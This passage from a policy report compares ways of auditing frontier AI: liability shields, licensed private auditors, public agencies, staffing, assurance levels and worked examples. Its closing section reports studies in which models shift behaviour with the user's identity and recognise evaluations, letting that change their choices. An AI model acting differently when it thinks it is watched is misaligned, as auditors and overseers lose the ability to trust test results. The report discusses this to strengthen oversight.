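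If a certificate from a licensed auditor reduced a developer's liability, the developer would benefit from it whether or not its models were safe. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages and a certificate would halve that. It could spend $40 million making its models safe enough to satisfy a strict auditor, or $5 million to satisfy a lenient one, and get the same legal protection. Legal protection therefore strengthens the incentive to shop around for a lenient auditor, which is the main weakness of the licensing model.

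Lawsuits also reveal facts that audits miss, because courts can order a company to hand over its internal messages. If a liability shield ended cases early, those messages might never come out, and victims would bear losses that the developer could have prevented, even where the auditor had made an obvious mistake.

In American medical law, a regulator's approval blocks some lawsuits but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks most state lawsuits over its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved it. The protection for devices follows a detailed review by a public agency, so a certificate from a private auditor in a new field is much weaker grounds for blocking a lawsuit.

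The federal draft protects auditors instead of developers. If a model assessed by a licensed auditor caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that followed the centre's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small auditor might be unable to get insurance, because the damages from a single lawsuit could exceed everything it had ever earned. Langenbucher's warning that strict liability would lead auditors to carry out excessive checks also supports limiting their liability.

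But immunity as broad as the draft's would have blocked negligence claims in the PIP case. PIP went bankrupt, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland. Germany's highest civil court rejected one such claim in 2017, while a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that the firm had been negligent. Hadfield and Clark also note that the agencies that rated risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis were shielded from liability and had no formal government oversight. The draft would provide that oversight, but victims would depend almost entirely on the government to discipline a careless auditor.

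A cap on an auditor's damages would keep insurance affordable without excusing negligence. California's final rule for developers has the advantage of letting a court give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. A legislature could offer a larger reward by exempting audited developers from punitive damages, which courts impose on top of compensation, and cancelling the exemption for any developer that misled its auditor. Boeing would have lost such an exemption for deceiving the FAA about MCAS.

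## Which arrangement suits which kind of audit?

Licensing determines which private firms may audit AI systems, but legislators still have to decide which audits to leave to those firms and which to give to public officials. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for an answer in nine industries where governments already face this choice.

### What nine industries do

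Eight of the nine cases are American, and the other is the EU's system for large online platforms. In each case, Stein and colleagues recorded who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors. They then scored the conditions that auditors face, using rough substitutes for things that are hard to measure:

- harm to outsiders, from the British government's register of national risks
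- uncertainty about the risks, from the length of the technical standards and the share still in draft
- the cost of checking, from how invasive an audit has to be
- the sensitivity of the information, from official secrecy rules
- market concentration, from an index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares

They also scored public attention and the scarcity of auditors' skills. The table gives their scores on the five main factors, where 1 is low and 3 is high. The last column is a simple average of the five, which they do not report.

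| What auditors check | Harm | Uncertainty | Cost of checking | Sensitivity | Concentration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Aircraft | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Medical software | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
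| Large online platforms | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Financial securities | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Radio devices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Company accounts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Advanced AI | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 1.6 to 3.0 |

The scores at the two ends of the table match what governments do. Public officials play a large part in auditing aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity. Private bodies test radio devices and judge the results, while officials only supervise them.

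Scores in the middle of the range predict very little about which arrangement an industry uses. Four industries average 2.0, and each has a different one: the FDA reviews medical software itself, a self-regulatory body audits power companies, accredited private assessors check many defence contractors, and online platforms hire their own auditors.

Some of the scores are also hard to defend. For medical software, the measure of harm is the risk register's entry for an accident with dangerous goods, and for online platforms it is the entry for public disorder. Both entries have a "limited" impact and a probability of 1–5%, yet medical software scores high and platforms score low.

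AI's scores cover most of the scale, from about the same as radio devices if its risks are modest to higher than nuclear plants if they are severe. People therefore have to decide how dangerous AI is before they can use the method to choose an auditor.

### From description to advice

Stein and colleagues turn these patterns into three steps for a government. It should first judge how critical an audit is, based on harm, uncertainty, cost of checking and secrecy, then ask who has the staff and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. Finally, it should choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

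For AI, they conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks and require access to the model's internals. Officials could appoint outside specialists to help. Private firms under public supervision could audit companies' procedures, do most security audits and run standard benchmark tests.

Stein and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from what other industries do to what AI regulators should do. They acknowledge that they describe existing systems and do not measure how well those systems work. Following a theory from institutional economics, they assume that oversight works when the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions. But an industry's history may explain a strong public auditor just as well. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began to review drugs before sale only after a poisonous medicine killed more than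 100 people in 1937. Aviation is near the top of the table for public involvement, yet its regulator handed most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

A better argument for having public bodies lead is that officials learn by auditing. Stein and colleagues advise government institutes to do some audits themselves partly for this reason. An agency that only reads other people's reports may lose the ability to recognise a bad one. In several of the nine industries, officials first did the audits themselves, learned enough to write standard procedures and then passed more of the work to private auditors. On this view, it would be a mistake for a government to start with private auditors.

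### How many officials would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of public staff to audit AI. They divided the number of officials who audit an industry by that industry's revenue, then applied that ratio to the American generative AI industry of 2024, which they put at $25 billion.

| Industry | Officials counted | Revenue used | Officials per $1 billion | Scaled to AI |
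|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | about $0.5 billion | 67 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 29 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Accounting | 2 | $145 billion | about 0 | under 30 |

The highest and lowest figures are both doubtful. The nuclear figure treats spending on cybersecurity as the industry's revenue. Sales of nuclear electricity run to tens of billions of dollars, and using those instead would scale the same 36 officials to a few dozen at most. The accounting figure includes only the two people at the SEC who handle the PCAOB's appointments and budget, not the hundreds who work for the PCAOB itself. Supervising private auditors properly takes far more people than the table suggests.

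Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of work, as Stein and colleagues accept. If AI revenue doubled, the method's estimate of the number of officials needed would double too, even if the same six companies built the same number of models.

Their other estimate, of how many people each task needs, is more useful. If the risks proved high, a demanding test of a model, such as having weapons experts try to get dangerous help from it, would take 10 to 100 people for a month. Reviewing a developer's quality controls would take one to three people for two to eight weeks.

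### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, both commercial and nonprofit, to do most audits of frontier AI. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading work. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB could inspect the auditors, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

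There are two reasons not to make governments the main auditors. Models change quickly, and most governments have trouble hiring and keeping people who understand them. It could also concentrate too much power, because governments already regulate AI companies and use AI for national security. The same institution could write the rules, decide whether a company had broken them and control what the public learned. Brundage and colleagues would rather spread these functions among organisations that have different incentives and fail in different ways.

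The White House has recently influenced CAISI, so this concern is not only theoretical. But power can also stay concentrated under private auditing. Four accounting firms dominate the audits of large companies, and a few donors support most of the nonprofits that examine frontier models. Developers also keep much of the power if they choose their auditor. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that would probably gain from a larger market for private audits.

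The proposal needs more or less public involvement depending on how certain an audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a brief check that relies on the company's word to an audit that could expose deception.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | Rough cost | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks, mainly queries and some internal information | Obvious faults in one system | $300,000–$600,000 | One organisation or a small team |
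| 2, moderate | Months, with a partial view inside models, documents and interviews | Negligence and selective reporting in the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Accredited auditors |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Several accredited auditors, with money from someone other than the developer |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and checks on the chips | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement |

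They recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with roughly the time and access of a level 2 audit, but it studied one question instead of the whole company.

That difference matters because an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, an audit might correctly find that a developer's main product refuses dangerous requests, but miss the larger danger from a more capable internal model that staff use without the same safeguards.

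The two positions are closer at the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues rule out payment by the developer at level 3 and expect level 4 to require a government for legitimacy, enforcement and secret information. They disagree with Stein and colleagues mainly about who should test models for critical risks in the meantime.

### Who has to act on the result?

Both positions focus on who does the audit, while the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on what audits should achieve. It warns that a poorly designed auditing system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

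Miranda Bogen, one of its writers, once led responsible AI strategy at Meta. She argues that tests by outsiders will not change how companies act unless other measures back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The center also warns about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors, and notes that most industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

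These warnings apply to every kind of auditor. A government tester who finds a fault but cannot require a repair has the same problem as a private tester.

### Three audits scored

The table below scores three examples on the scale that Stein and colleagues use. The scores are rough judgements, and another person might reasonably change several of them by a point.

| | Weapons test before release | Yearly audit of safety procedures | Bias audit of a hiring tool |
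|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of checking | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Concentration | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

### A weapons test before release

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and officials want to know whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. Testing the model on published chemistry questions would give them only part of the answer. The testers would also need to know which steps real weapons programmes have failed at, and governments keep that secret.

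Stein and colleagues would give this test to a public body, perhaps with outside specialists it had appointed and cleared. Brundage and colleagues would probably split it, with a private auditor running the part that needs only public knowledge and officials or cleared experts running the secret part. Either way, the government has to supply the secrets and decide who sees them, so a government agency is the natural choice to lead.

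The agency would need a much larger staff than CAISSI has. If six developers each released four important models a year and each test took 10 to 100 people for a month, the agency would need 20 to 200 full-time testers. At $500,000 each, they would cost between $10 million and $100 million a year. The lower figure is CAISSI's whole budget, and both figures cover only one kind of test.

The testers would also have to hide their questions from the developer. Google DeepMind has tried a way to do this in a pilot with AVERI. DeepMind's staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They expect the method to be most useful for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

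A good test would cover the model together with the tools, memory and budget available to it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes OpenAI guidance that a model's abilities depend on these. A model that cannot plan a chemical synthesis from memory might be able to with a chemistry database and a hundred attempts.

Someone must also decide in advance what counts as failure. AI Governance Weekly (2026) reported in August that the White House had invited developers to take voluntary tests without publishing binding criteria or pass marks. For this kind of audit, an agency needs the power to delay a release at least as much as it needs good testers.

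### A yearly audit of safety procedures

Another kind of audit checks each year whether a developer follows its own safety plan, as the Illinois law will require. The auditor reads incident reports, interviews staff and traces some decisions from the first warning to the final approval. Auditors in other industries already do much of this work, and little of the information would endanger the public if it leaked.

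Both groups would choose private auditors under public supervision. Brundage and colleagues would want a level 2 audit from the most advanced developers.

Stein and colleagues reach the same answer because private firms already have the skills and the information is less sensitive. But efficiency is a weaker reason here than in accounting, where auditors check thousands of companies. The main tasks in their estimate add up to at most about 40 weeks of one person's work for each developer, so five officials could cover all six companies that signed the White House accord. A real audit would probably take longer, but a shortage of staff alone would not force a government to use private firms. The better reasons are that private auditors would be harder for politicians to control, and that their experience of other companies would help them recognise poor management.

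The Gujarat trial is good evidence for having someone other than the developer assign and pay private auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution that would accredit and fund AI evaluators. It could raise the money through a levy on developers and match each developer with a qualified auditor.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own organisation, wants more flexibility. It says developers may bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. That may suit a technical test, but a company should not decide when an auditor looks at its managers' mistakes. An auditor who could visit only after a successful launch might never see the decision to postpone a safety test.

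### A bias audit of a hiring tool

Stein and colleagues leave audits of finished products out of their study, but their method extends easily to a tool that ranks job applicants. The test is cheap and fairly standard, there are many employers, and the information is private but not a state secret. The tool gets the same average score as company accounts, so private firms should do most of the audits, with officials supervising them.

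Brundage and colleagues focus on frontier developers and expect other products to need checks designed for their own sector. They add that an audit of a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model underneath. Without that model audit, an employer's auditor could still measure whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, but would struggle to explain why or predict what the next version of the model would do.

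New York already has private auditors for these tools, but choosing auditors is not enough if the law covers too little. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes New York's law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and having a public agency do every audit would not broaden it.

Licensed private auditors would suit this work if the city knew which employers used such tools. Vendors could report their customers to a public register, and the city could assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their calculations. It could also send employers made-up applications, as researchers do in audit studies, without the employers' permission.

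### What no arrangement can fix

An auditor needs an accepted way to tell a good result from a bad one. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside evaluators' new access to AI companies produces useful results. An official with a search warrant and a nonprofit invited by the company could read the same record of a model behaving oddly, measure the behaviour differently, and still not know whether it was a harmless error or an early sign of danger. Repeating tests over several years and comparing auditors' predictions with what later happened would do more to solve this problem than changing the auditor.

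Experts are also scarce under every arrangement. If a specialist leaves METR for a government agency, the agency gains a tester but the total number of testers stays the same. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) described AI assurance as an "emerging field".

Strict independence rules would worsen the shortage of qualified testers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has published a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether a developer will invite them back. The criticism is fair, but stricter rules would exclude some current testers, and governments or others would need years to train new ones.

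The hardest problem may be that models can behave differently depending on who is using them. In Transluce's August 2026 study, *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models identical tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter belonged to well-known people in AI, and the rest to unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

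The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. The effects were larger with some safety researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. One of the largest overall shifts was also with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

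Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 were less confident with her than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Reading the models' reasoning would rarely have revealed this. In the main Claude tests, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in less than 1% of cases.

The researchers did not find obvious harm, and a slightly less confident model isn't dangerous. But an auditor who logs in with a work email address may see somewhat different behaviour from what the public sees. Using ordinary customer accounts would help, although models can identify some people from their writing style alone.

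A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for not saying how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that information, an auditor cannot correct the results. Auditors of every kind should therefore compare their test results with records of real use, which requires more access and raises privacy problems.

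### The arrangements compared

The last table rates each arrangement on the six questions about auditors' selection, payment, criteria, access, readers and consequences. "Strong" means the arrangement is likely to help an auditor be honest and effective. "Evidence" means a study or documented case, named in the table, supports the rating. "Argument" means the rating rests on reasoning that nobody has properly tested. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, so it supports the ratings less firmly for AI than for those fields.

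The licensed form gets a low rating for selection and payment because Gujarat's original system licensed auditors but let plants choose and pay them.

| | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sets the criteria? | What may the auditor see? | Who reads the result? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired private firm | Weak (evidence: Gujarat) | Weak (evidence: Gujarat) | Weak (argument) | Mixed (evidence: New York) | Mixed (evidence: New York) | Weak (evidence: New York) |
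| Government agency | Strong (argument) | Mixed (evidence: FDA fees) | Mixed (evidence: secret White House framework) | Strong with a law (evidence: FDA) | Mixed (evidence: British and US testers) | Strong with a law (evidence: thalidomide) |
| Industry body | Mixed (argument) | Mixed (argument) | Weak (argument) | Strong (evidence: INPO) | Mixed (evidence: INPO and FINRA) | Weak without a regulator (evidence: Responsible Care) |
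| Nonprofit with donors | Weak (evidence: METR) | Strong (argument) | Mixed (argument) | Mixed (evidence: METR) | Mixed (evidence: METR) | Weak (argument) |
| International organisation | Strong (argument) | Mixed (evidence: IAEA budget) | Weak (argument) | Mixed (evidence: Iraq and Iran) | Mixed (argument) | Mixed (evidence: North Korea and Thailand) |
| Licensed private firm | Weak if the company chooses (evidence: Gujarat) | Weak if the company pays (evidence: Gujarat) | Strong (argument) | Mixed (evidence: PIP) | Strong if the government sees it all (argument) | Mixed (evidence: PCAOB) |
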